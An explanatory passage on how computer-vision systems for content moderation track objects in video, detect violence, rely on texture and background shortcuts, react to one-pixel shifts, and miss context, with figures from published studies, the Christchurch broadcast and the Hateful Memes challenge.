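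In a follow-up study, Hosseini and colleagues traced the failure to how the service sampled video: it read one frame from each second, always at the same position. They recommended choosing the frames at random, and when they simulated this, none of the labels described the inserted picture. Random sampling would still catch a ten-frame event only about one time in three, but nobody could predict which frames it would skip. The results apply to the service as it was in spring 2017.

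### Linking boxes into tracks

A detector may return 90 boxes labelled "knife" from three seconds of video. The boxes alone do not show whether there is one knife or several, or whether the person holding a knife at the start is the one using it at the end. Tracking addresses this by giving each object an identity number that should stay the same from frame to frame.

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Survey*, describe the dominant approach, tracking by detection. A detector finds the objects in each new frame, and the software then matches the new boxes to the existing tracks. One measure of a match is the IoU between a track's last box and the new box. Suppose two people are walking to the left, and their boxes overlap as follows:

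| | New box 1 | New box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Track A | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Track B | 0.60 | 0.11 |

If the software took the best single match first, it would join track A to box 1 and leave track B with box 2, for a total of 0.85. Joining A to box 2 and B to box 1 gives a total of 1.03 and is correct here. Trackers therefore commonly use an assignment algorithm, such as the Hungarian method, to find the pairing with the highest total.

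Many trackers also predict where each object should have moved, and some compare its appearance with that of earlier detections. Position is unreliable when people cross paths, and appearance is unreliable when they are dressed alike.

SAM 3 combines a detector with a tracker that stores how each object looked in earlier frames. The tracker carries the known outlines forward, the detector searches the new frame, and the software matches the two sets by how much they overlap (IoU). Periodically, a confident detection replaces the tracker's outline, which limits the build-up of errors. Carion and colleagues tested the model on short videos, where it had to find and follow every object that matched a phrase, and it reached over 80% of the human score.

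### How tracks break

Tracks can break when an object passes behind something, leaves the picture or disappears at a cut. If the tracker does not recognise the object when it returns, it starts a new track. In a crowd, two people's tracks can swap. A platform that uses a track to keep a victim's face blurred would then blur the wrong person.

A common score for tracking is higher order tracking accuracy, or HOTA. *HOTA* (2020) defines it as the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score, averaged over a range of IoU requirements. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) gives the formula for association. For each correct detection, it divides the number of frames linked correctly by that number plus the missed and wrong links. Say a person is visible for 100 frames, and the tracker finds them in every frame but gives them a new identity halfway through. Detection is perfect, but each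 detection is linked to only 50 of the 100 frames:

HOTA = √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The scores below for HyperSSM, a 2026 tracker, come from *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), and the score for TBDQ-Net comes from a comparison in *TAQ-MOTR* (2026).

| Dataset | Footage | Tracker | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17 | Pedestrians | HyperSSM | 66.9 |
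| MOT20 | Dense crowds | HyperSSM | 65.2 |
| DanceTrack | Dancers who look alike | TBDQ-Net | 69.4 |
| SportsMOT | Basketball, volleyball and football | HyperSSM | 78.5 |

On DanceTrack, TBDQ-Net scored 80.8 for detection but only 59.8 for association, so it was much better at finding the dancers than at telling them apart. *The generator is the tracker* (2026) reports a similar gap for other specialist trackers. Ma and colleagues, many of whose experiments used footage of pedestrians, found instead that better detectors improved tracking by more than 10% and better linking by less than 5%. Given the same boxes, SORT, a simple tracker from 2016, performed about as well as many recent ones. Which stage is weaker probably depends on the footage. For example, a march of people in matching clothes is more like DanceTrack than like an ordinary street.

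*MOSEv2* (Ding, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, built from 5,024 videos with crowds, cuts and objects that vanish and return. In the main task, the model receives an object's outline in the first frame and has to follow the object through the video. The score is the average of two measures, how well the model's outlines overlap the correct ones and how accurate their edges are. SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3, scored 50.9 on MOSEv2, compared with 90.7 on DAVIS 2017, an older dataset in which most objects are prominent and isolated.

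Objects that returned after an absence were the hardest to follow, and the methods tested scored between 7.8 and 34.9 on these clips. SAMURAI, a variant of SAM 2, scored the highest, and SAM 2 itself scored 27.1. SAMURAI recovered more lost objects than SAM 2 but also marked more things that were not the object, and it scored 52.4 on clips where the object was absent, compared with 64.5 for SAM 2.

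SAM 3 raised the overall MOSEv2 score to 60.3. *Competitive Memory Readout for Robust Video Object Segmentation* (August 2026) reported 66.2 for a tuned version that came second in a MOSEv2 challenge, though on a separate set of test videos. That version still had much more difficulty with returning objects than with absent ones.

### Recognising movement and actions

Optical flow records movement without identifying objects. For each pixel, it estimates how far and in which direction that part of the picture moves before the next frame. If a bright spot is 10 pixels from the left edge in one frame and 13 pixels from it in the next, its flow is three pixels to the right. A swinging arm produces a patch of strong flow, while a shaking camera produces flow across the whole picture.

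An action recognition model takes a short clip and returns a label such as "fight". Some models use three-dimensional filters that cover several frames. A filter of three by three pixels over three frames has 27 weights per channel instead of nine, and can respond to a moving edge. Other models run an ordinary CNN on each frame and pass the results to a small second network that combines them over time.

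On the DVD violence dataset, *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) found that strong image networks with a light second stage, the simpler design, beat the video networks tested. The best video network had an F1 score of 0.647. Adding optical flow to an image network gave at most 0.735, no better than using the images alone. *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026) attributes a large benefit on the UCF-Crime dataset to flow. A method with flow scored 87.46% and two without it scored 75.41% and 82.30%, but those methods also differ in other ways.

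The UCF-Crime percentages give the chance that a random frame from a crime scores higher than a random normal frame, so guessing would give 50%. They are weak evidence about fights. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the dataset has 1,900 videos and covers 13 kinds of event, including arson. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026) counts only 15 test videos of abuse, arrest, assault or fighting, alongside 150 normal ones.

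Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, tested how well violence recognition carries over to unfamiliar footage. They trained small CNNs with a second stage on three datasets, using 16 frames from each clip. These are the accuracies of the version that did best when trained on all three:

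| Training data | SCVD | RWF-2000 | Real-Life Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 99.4% | 63.6% | 62.7% |
| RWF-2000 | 67.9% | 82.8% | 69.7% |
| Real-Life Violence | 63.2% | 60.9% | 96.7% |
| All three | 99.4% | 82.8% | 97.7% |

RWF-2000 contains equal numbers of fights and other scenes, so guessing would be right half the time. The model trained on SCVD was almost perfect on SCVD footage but not much better than guessing on RWF-2000. Training on all three datasets removed most of the gap, but a platform also receives videos unlike any of them. When Coşkun and colleagues trained the same model on two datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy was between 66.7% and 78.0%. Larger models may transfer better to unfamiliar footage.

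### The Christchurch broadcast

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Facebook vice-president Guy Rosen explained why the company's systems did not detect the video. Training a detector takes many thousands of examples, and footage of this kind was rare. The video also resembled harmless material such as live-streamed video games. Rosen argued that if the system flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers could miss a real attack.

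Nobody reported the broadcast while it was live, when it had fewer than 200 views. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook gave recently ended broadcasts a faster review only when users reported them for suicide, and the user who reported this one gave a different reason.

In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared, so about a fifth of the copies it found had got past the upload check. These figures exclude copies Facebook did not find, and Bloomberg Government's *Facebook, YouTube Blindsided by Mosque Shooter's Live Video* (2019) reported that users could still find the video hours later.

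Facebook found over 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some people edited it to defeat matching, while others filmed a television or recorded their screens. Filming a screen can alter the framing, angle and colours at once, so a perceptual hash may fail to match the copy to the original. Facebook therefore also compared soundtracks, which identified some copies that its image matching missed.

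### Live video in 2025 and 2026

Live moderation has to judge a video before the rest of it is available, and quickly enough for someone to intervene. In 2021 Shenkman and colleagues considered this generally impractical for social media platforms, largely because of the computing power it required. Computing is less of an obstacle now, as SAM 3 can follow about five objects in close to real time on one data-centre chip. *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) describes a model trained on clips of one or two seconds, so that it can raise an alarm during an event. With current tools, a platform can check sampled frames for nudity, compare a stream with known videos, follow a visible weapon and score each short clip for violence.

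False alarms are a harder problem. By Rosen's timings, the Christchurch broadcast lasted 17 minutes, or 510 two-second clips. If a model wrongly flagged one harmless clip in 1,000, and its errors were independent, 40% of harmless broadcasts of that length would trigger at least one alarm. The system could wait for several alarms in a row, but it would react later and miss some brief attacks. Rosen put the number of broadcasts on Facebook at millions per day, and even if only one harmless broadcast in 1,000 triggered an alarm, every million harmless broadcasts would produce 1,000 false alarms.

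The platforms' own live systems may perform better or worse than these research results suggest. But the error rates on unfamiliar footage are a reason to use violence scores to decide which broadcasts reviewers watch first, rather than to cut broadcasts off automatically. A broadcast delay, like those on television, would give reviewers more time. Rosen rejected the idea in 2019 because there were too many broadcasts for a delay to help, and because it would also delay users' reports.

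## What the network relies on: texture, background and familiar examples

A moderation model can misjudge a picture that nobody has altered to get past it. Brittleness of this kind means errors caused by ordinary variation, such as an unusual setting, poor light or a slightly different crop. It has three main causes:

- A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. If most training pictures of guns show a hand around the grip, the hand itself may raise the "gun" score.
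- Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training images and those it meets in use, such as paintings uploaded to a site whose nudity filter learned from photographs.
- Sensitivity to small shifts and rotations means that the score changes when the picture moves by a pixel or the object tilts by a few degrees.

A shortcut is hard to notice when the test pictures resemble the training pictures, because it still produces correct labels. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts by making pictures in which the real feature and the suspected shortcut point to different labels. Most of these experiments used everyday objects from ImageNet, not banned content, so applying their results to moderation is partly inference.

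### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether CNNs rely more on surface texture or, as was usually thought, combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used software to put the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as an elephant's skin onto a cat. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories, using only originals that all four of their CNNs had labelled correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on a category. Across its nine experiments, the study had 97 participants.

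The measure, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a score of 0.64 for "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three labels.

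The shape bias measure excludes pictures for which a network gives neither the shape's label nor the texture's. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the same pictures through their own ResNet-50. It gave the shape's label for 11.7% of them and the texture's label for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. It gave some other label for the remaining 40%.

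*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that ImageNet pictures can be classified fairly accurately with little information about shape. The paper's BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified to score each small patch of a picture separately and average the results. It ignores how the patches are arranged, so a picture of five loose wheels can score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, in pictures of 224 by 224, the correct label was among its five highest scores for 87.6% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the CNN that started the boom in 2012.

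Because each patch has its own score, the researchers could see which patches counted most. The strongest evidence for a tench, a large fish, was often human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often pose with their catch. Lettering was the main evidence for a book jacket, and the network classified a photograph of a miniskirt with letters in it as a book jacket.

BagNets do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts in an image. How closely ordinary CNNs resemble them depends on the network. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. VGG-16 also treated parts of a picture more than about 30 pixels apart as nearly independent evidence. Deeper networks such as ResNet-50 combined information from distant parts more.

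Sports clothing is a hard case for any nudity filter that averages local evidence. Suppose that each patch of bare skin adds 3 to the "nude" total and every other patch subtracts 1. These are invented figures for two pictures of 100 patches each:

```
wrestler filling the frame, 60 skin patches    (60 × 3 − 40) / 100 = 1.4
naked person farther away, 40 skin patches     (40 × 3 − 60) / 100 = 0.6
```

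The wrestler gets the higher score unless the patches showing genitals score very highly. Smooth sand, plaster or leather in a skin-like colour could also raise the score. Both cases are inferences from how the networks work. The documented errors come from the older filters, which counted skin-coloured pixels and flagged people in bikinis. Developers can lower the risk by adding images of athletes and close-ups of body parts to the training data as harmless examples.

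### Does the bias come from convolution?

Hermann and colleagues argue that the training data matters more than the network's design. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, once with the shape as the correct label and once with the texture. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter. On this set, both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so convolution does not prevent a network from using overall shape.

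Random cropping, a routine step in training, partly explains this reliance on texture. Developers randomly alter their training pictures to add variety, which is called data augmentation. The standard method selects a random part of the picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it. The result rarely shows an elephant's outline but still shows the texture of its skin. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In separate runs, Hermann and colleagues kept random crops but made them larger, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. Shape bias reached 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

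Geirhos and colleagues had already shifted the same architecture further towards shape. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but it labelled 60.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A second network, trained on both versions and then fine-tuned on the originals, reached 76.7%, but the 81% shape bias comes from the first network. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, found that some published remedies had no significant effect.

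Later researchers have objected that the original test exaggerated the bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape. The "textures" also contained bits of outline, a flaw that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) documents too. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have pushed them towards shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape bias as much as training on repainted pictures did.

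Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. They smoothed away texture while keeping edges, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid destroys an object's overall shape, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts. The figures show how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept:

| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape broken | Local shape broken |
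|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

On this evidence, the older ResNet-50 depended mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and much less on surface pattern. That fits the BagNet result, because a 33-pixel patch can contain an ear as well as fur. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was broken. Design also plays some part, since two compact CNNs, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy. The test has weaknesses. It used 20 people and 800 pictures, and most of the pictures were chosen because a ResNet-50 was confident about them. Shuffling also adds false edges, which some modern training methods happen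 to prepare a network for.

Researchers still dispute whether image models favour texture over shape. In a small test with conflicting texture and shape cues, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image models still favoured texture, and that training them with guidance from text made them rely more on shape.

A side experiment by Burgert and colleagues may be their most useful result for moderation. When they trained the same ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, it depended more on colour for medical scans and more on texture for aerial and satellite pictures. The network relied on whichever features were useful in its training data. Skin colour and smoothness are useful for finding nudity, so a nudity filter may depend on them much more than an ImageNet classifier does. Its developers could check by running the same test on it.

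### Backgrounds and unfamiliar places

Objects tend to appear in typical settings, so a network can use the background as a shortcut for recognising them. In a well-known example, a commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona measured the effect with wildlife cameras. These cameras take pictures when something moves and stay in one place, so the background hardly changes. The dataset held 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The researchers trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten places, then tested it on pictures taken at those places on other days and on pictures from nine new places.

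| Share of animals mislabelled | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping halved the errors but did not close the gap, perhaps because light, camera type and viewing angle also differ between places. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019), reported that accuracy sometimes fell "catastrophically" in new regions, where unfamiliar species add to the problem. It proposed finding the animals with a general detector and then training a classifier on a small set of local labels.

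Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated object from background directly. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves traces that can lower accuracy by themselves. The fair comparison is therefore between an object on a background from its own class and the same object on a background from a random class. These are the accuracies of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on the nine classes only:

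| Test picture | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The two networks perform equally well on unaltered pictures, but the wrong background lowers the first one's accuracy by 6.0 points and the second's by 14.3. An ordinary accuracy figure does not show this difference. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the dependence on backgrounds. More accurate networks generally lost less accuracy when the background changed.

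For 87.5% of objects, a search of the collection found at least one background that made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure and a poor guide to errors on ordinary uploads. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 percentage points, but lowered it on unaltered ones, where the background is real evidence that people also use.

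The same trade-off applies to a weapons filter. A knife in a kitchen is more likely to be harmless, so a filter that ignored kitchens would raise more false alarms, while one that depended on them could miss a threat filmed in a kitchen. This is an inference, because no experiment described here measured it for knives. Coşkun and colleagues documented a related failure when they tested violence models on unfamiliar footage, but those sets of videos differed in more than their backgrounds.

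### Why moving a picture by one pixel can change its label

Moving an object within an image can change the sum or average that a convolutional network takes over its feature map, even though its filters apply the same weights everywhere. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that most networks shrink their maps along the way by keeping only every second position, so the result depends on which positions they keep. If they kept every position, the object's pattern should move with it and the result should stay the same.

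Take one row of a feature map, with positions numbered from 0, and a layer that keeps positions 0, 2 and 4:

```
position                0   1   2   3   4   5     total kept

narrow response         0   0   9   0   0   0         9
after one-pixel shift   0   0   0   9   0   0         0

broad response          0   3   6   3   0   0         6
after one-pixel shift   0   0   3   6   3   0         6
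```

The narrow response disappears when the object moves by one pixel, because its peak lands on a position that the layer discards. The broad response keeps its total because it spreads over neighbouring positions. This is an example of the sampling theorem, which requires sampling a signal at least twice as often as its fastest variation. A deep network repeats the shrinking many times. In InceptionResNetV2 the combined factor is 60 in each direction, so the output is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

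Blurring each map before shrinking it would solve the problem in a purely linear network. Real networks contain non-linear steps such as ReLU, which can make the maps sharp again, and Azulay and Weiss found that blurring helped only partly. Data augmentation also helped only partly, because the networks learned to tolerate shifts only in pictures much like those in the training set, where photographers had usually framed the subject in a typical way.

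Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and ran them through six CNNs. In the harshest test, which placed a small copy of the picture on a black background, the top label changed up to 30% of the time. With ordinary crops, it changed for 5% to 14% of pictures in five of the networks, and the top label's score changed by 0.03 to 0.06 on average.

If a nudity filter's score moved as much, a photograph scoring 0.78 could fall on either side of a removal threshold of 0.8. Two users who post the same photograph, cropped slightly differently by their phones, could get different decisions. This is again an inference, since the networks in the test sorted pictures into 1,000 everyday classes. A platform could avoid the inconsistency by grouping near-identical copies with perceptual hashes and applying one decision to each group.

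Newer networks are more stable, but not fully stable. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a random one-pixel shift changed the label for 5.5% of pictures with ResNet-50, 5.6% with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and 2.4% with DINOv2, a large vision transformer. The embeddings changed more. The researchers used them to match each picture to the most similar of about 1,300 others in the same class. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the match for around 40% of pictures. This test is strict, because many pictures in a class are almost equally similar, but the result matters for the many moderation classifiers that take a CLIP embedding as input.

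Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the picture, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. When the picture shifts, the same crop usually still scores highest. With DINOv2, this reduced the share of changed results from 38% to about 5% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Rotation is a different problem because a network applies the same filter at every position in an image, but not at every angle. The vertical-edge filter from the worked example of Open NSFW gives zero for a horizontal edge. A network can recognise a tilted object only if it learned filters for that angle during training, which helps explain why Alcorn and colleagues could sometimes change a label by tilting an object eight degrees.

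### Benchmarks for unfamiliar images

Researchers track progress on brittleness with test sets that keep ImageNet's labels but change the pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes one such set, ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and digital artefacts, at five strengths. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the score. For each kind of damage, a network's score is its error rate across the five strengths divided by AlexNet's on the same pictures. If AlexNet mislabels 80% of blurred pictures and another network mislabels 40%, that network scores 50% for blur. The final score is the average over all 15 kinds, and lower is better.

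ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs. Its makers downloaded many pictures of each object and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified with no more than 15% confidence in the correct label, according to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as a set of new photographs that volunteers or paid contributors took on request, with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

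Early results were poor. ResNet-50 started at zero on ImageNet-A by design. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNets were hardly more robust than AlexNet after adjusting for the newer networks' higher accuracy on clean pictures. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 22.4% of hand-drawn sketches of the same classes.

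*DINOv3* (2025) compares the strongest image models of August 2025. The best scores belong to DINOv3 itself, which learned from images without labels, and to Perception Encoder, which learned from images paired with text:

| Test | Best score in August 2025 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 89.3% correct | Perception Encoder |
| ImageNet-A | 89.0% correct | Perception Encoder |
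| ObjectNet | 80.2% correct | Perception Encoder |
| Sketches | 71.9% correct | Perception Encoder |
| ImageNet-C | 19.6 (AlexNet = 100) | DINOv3 |

Newer models have probably exceeded some of these scores. The best model now labels photographs that a ResNet-50 could not label about as accurately as ordinary ones, but it is still less accurate on sketches and objects seen from unusual viewpoints.

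Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that training sets collected from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests a model on anything new. They designed six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. One large CLIP-based model labelled 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics. The distortions were hard for people too. The best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of them, although people did better on the strongest version of one distortion, which reduced the picture to bent vertical lines.

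Models and people also failed on different pictures. The agreement between their mistakes ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical mistakes. A reviewer's sense of which uploads are easy is therefore a poor guide to which ones a filter will get wrong.

Good scores on these benchmarks do not necessarily carry over to moderation filters, many of which use older networks or much smaller training sets. Riccio and colleagues found that nudity filters made errors on art, and Qu and colleagues found that such filters did worse when a test included AI-generated images. Art and AI-generated images both keep changing after a filter is trained, so its developers need to label fresh samples of uploads to check whether it still works.

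## Context: why the pixels may not settle the decision

Suppose that developers removed every fault described so far, so that a filter no longer depended on backgrounds and gave the same score when a picture moved by a pixel. It would still make some wrong decisions, because moderation rules often depend on more than which objects a picture contains. They also depend on context, the facts that decide what an image means or whether a platform allows it. There are three kinds of context:

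| Kind of context | Example | Where a system could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Relations inside the picture | A hand holds a knife to a loaf of bread, or to somebody's throat | In the pixels |
| Words joined to the picture | A caption turns a photograph of a skunk into an insult | In the post's text, or in the pixels if the words are printed on the picture |
| Facts outside the picture and its words | Who posted it, to whom and why, and which local rule applies | In account data or messages, or nowhere on the platform |

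Any image model can in principle learn relations within a picture, although the best F1 score for relations in the Falcon team's test was only 55.2%. Words printed on a picture are also pixels, but a nudity classifier has no output for them. The image may contain no evidence of why someone posted it, and in that case a larger network or more training pictures cannot help the model determine the purpose.

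### One picture, two correct answers

The argument against deciding from pixels alone has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Under some rules, a platform should keep one post of an image and remove another post of the same image.
2. A classifier that receives only the pixels gives identical images the same score, and so the same decision.
3. It therefore gets at least one of the two posts wrong.

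The second premise is true of CNNs and vision transformers alike, and a person who sees only the picture is in the same position.

Facebook's rules support the premise that a moderation decision can depend on more than an image's pixels. In 2020 they prohibited photographs of uncovered female nipples but made an exception for posts that raised awareness of breast cancer, so the decision depended on the purpose of the post. The company also promised to apply rulings by the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, to other copies of a post. Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) limits that promise to "identical content with parallel context", which suggests that identical images can call for different decisions in different contexts.

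Take 100 posts of one photograph, of which the rules allow 70 and prohibit 30. All 100 get the same score, so any threshold keeps them all or removes them all. Keeping them all gets 30 wrong and removing them all gets 70 wrong. Removing a random share *q* of them doesn't help:

expected errors = 70*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 40*q*

The total is lowest when *q* is zero, so the best pixel-only rule still gets 30 posts wrong. In general, the minimum number of errors is the size of the smaller group.

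A platform may also have reasons not to choose the rule with the fewest errors. If it considers a missed violation three times as bad as a wrongful removal, keeping all 100 posts gives a weighted error total of 90 (30 missed violations × 3), and removing them all gives 70 (70 wrongful removals × 1). It would then remove every post, including the 70 its own rules allow.

Such pictures are probably rare, since most uploads, like a holiday photograph of a beach, are harmless whoever posts them. If one upload in 1,000 shows a picture with the 70/30 split, the unavoidable errors affect 300 in every million uploads. The argument therefore does not show that classifiers are useless. But the errors are concentrated in the subjects for which platforms write exceptions, such as health and education.

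Another reply is that a platform can give its system the caption and account data as well. This accepts the argument and removes its second premise, because two posts of the same picture are then no longer identical inputs. How much it helps depends on how well the extra information separates the two groups. Here are invented figures for the same 100 posts:

| | Allowed | Prohibited | Better decision | Errors |
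|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption mentions breast cancer | 60 | 5 | Keep | 5 |
| Caption does not | 10 | 25 | Remove | 10 |

The caption halves the errors, from 30 to 15. The remaining 15 are posts whose captions are misleading or missing.

Platforms can also send uncertain cases to human reviewers, but these pictures may not be among them. A nudity classifier estimates whether a picture shows nudity, and a clear photograph of a breast may score 0.98 whatever its purpose. Under the three-way rule for Yahoo's model, the platform would remove it without review. The platform would have to send such pictures to reviewers because of their subject, whatever their score, and show the reviewers the surrounding facts too.

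### The Hateful Memes challenge

Researchers at Facebook built a test on the same principle. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, describe a set of 10,000 memes, pictures with short captions printed on them. Many of the hateful ones have a near-twin in which only the picture or only the caption is different and the result is harmless. The paper illustrates the idea with mild examples that are not in the dataset:

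| Picture | Caption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "Love the way you smell today" | Mean |
| Roses | "Love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| Skunk | "Skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

A model that receives only the picture must give both skunk memes the same label, and a model that receives only the words must give both memes with the compliment the same label, so each model gets at least one of the three memes wrong. A model that combines picture and words can get all three right.

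To build the set, the researchers started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and pictures that were not memes left 162,000. About 46,000 of these had English text and contained no slurs, nudity or other obvious violations. Annotators then rebuilt memes with stock photographs that preserved the original meaning, and a different group rated how hateful the results were. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless. The work took an average of 27 minutes per finished meme.

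Hate speech was defined as an attack on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Attacks on terrorist groups did not count, but equating a terrorist group with an ethnicity did. A model therefore needs some knowledge of the world as well as the ability to read the meme.

Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only a fifth of the hateful ones are hateful because of the picture or the words alone. The first results were:

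| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only (ResNet-152, a CNN) | 52.7% |
| Words only (BERT, a language model) | 62.8% |
| Average of those two models' scores | 63.2% |
| Best combined model (Visual BERT) | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

The CNN did little better than guessing. The language model did better, partly because when either the picture or the words alone made a meme hateful, it was almost always the words. Averaging the two models' scores added almost nothing, and models that combined picture and words at an earlier stage generally did best.

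Facebook also ran a public competition, scored on a new set of memes. More than 3,000 people took part. DrivenData, which hosted the competition, reports on its *Hateful Memes* page that the top five entries reached accuracies of 70% to 75%, compared with under 65% for the best of the original models. Their AUROC, the chance that a random hateful meme scores higher than a random harmless one, was between 0.79 and 0.84.

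Recent models have almost closed the gap with people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, compare their own method, ProKDA, with several others, including RA-HMD, the method in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025). All the models below are small vision-language models with seven or eight billion adjustable values:

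| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without training on memes | 63.4% |
| The same model, trained on the labels | 75.6% |
| RA-HMD (2025) | 80.8% |
| MemeReason (2026) | 81.2% |
| ProKDA (September 2026) | 83.5% |

The best score is now 1.2 percentage points below the human score, compared with 15.2 points below in 2020. On the original test set of 1,000 memes, a gap of 1.2 points would be 12 memes. The comparison is approximate, because the challenge has more than one test set and the human score comes from trained annotators, not experts.

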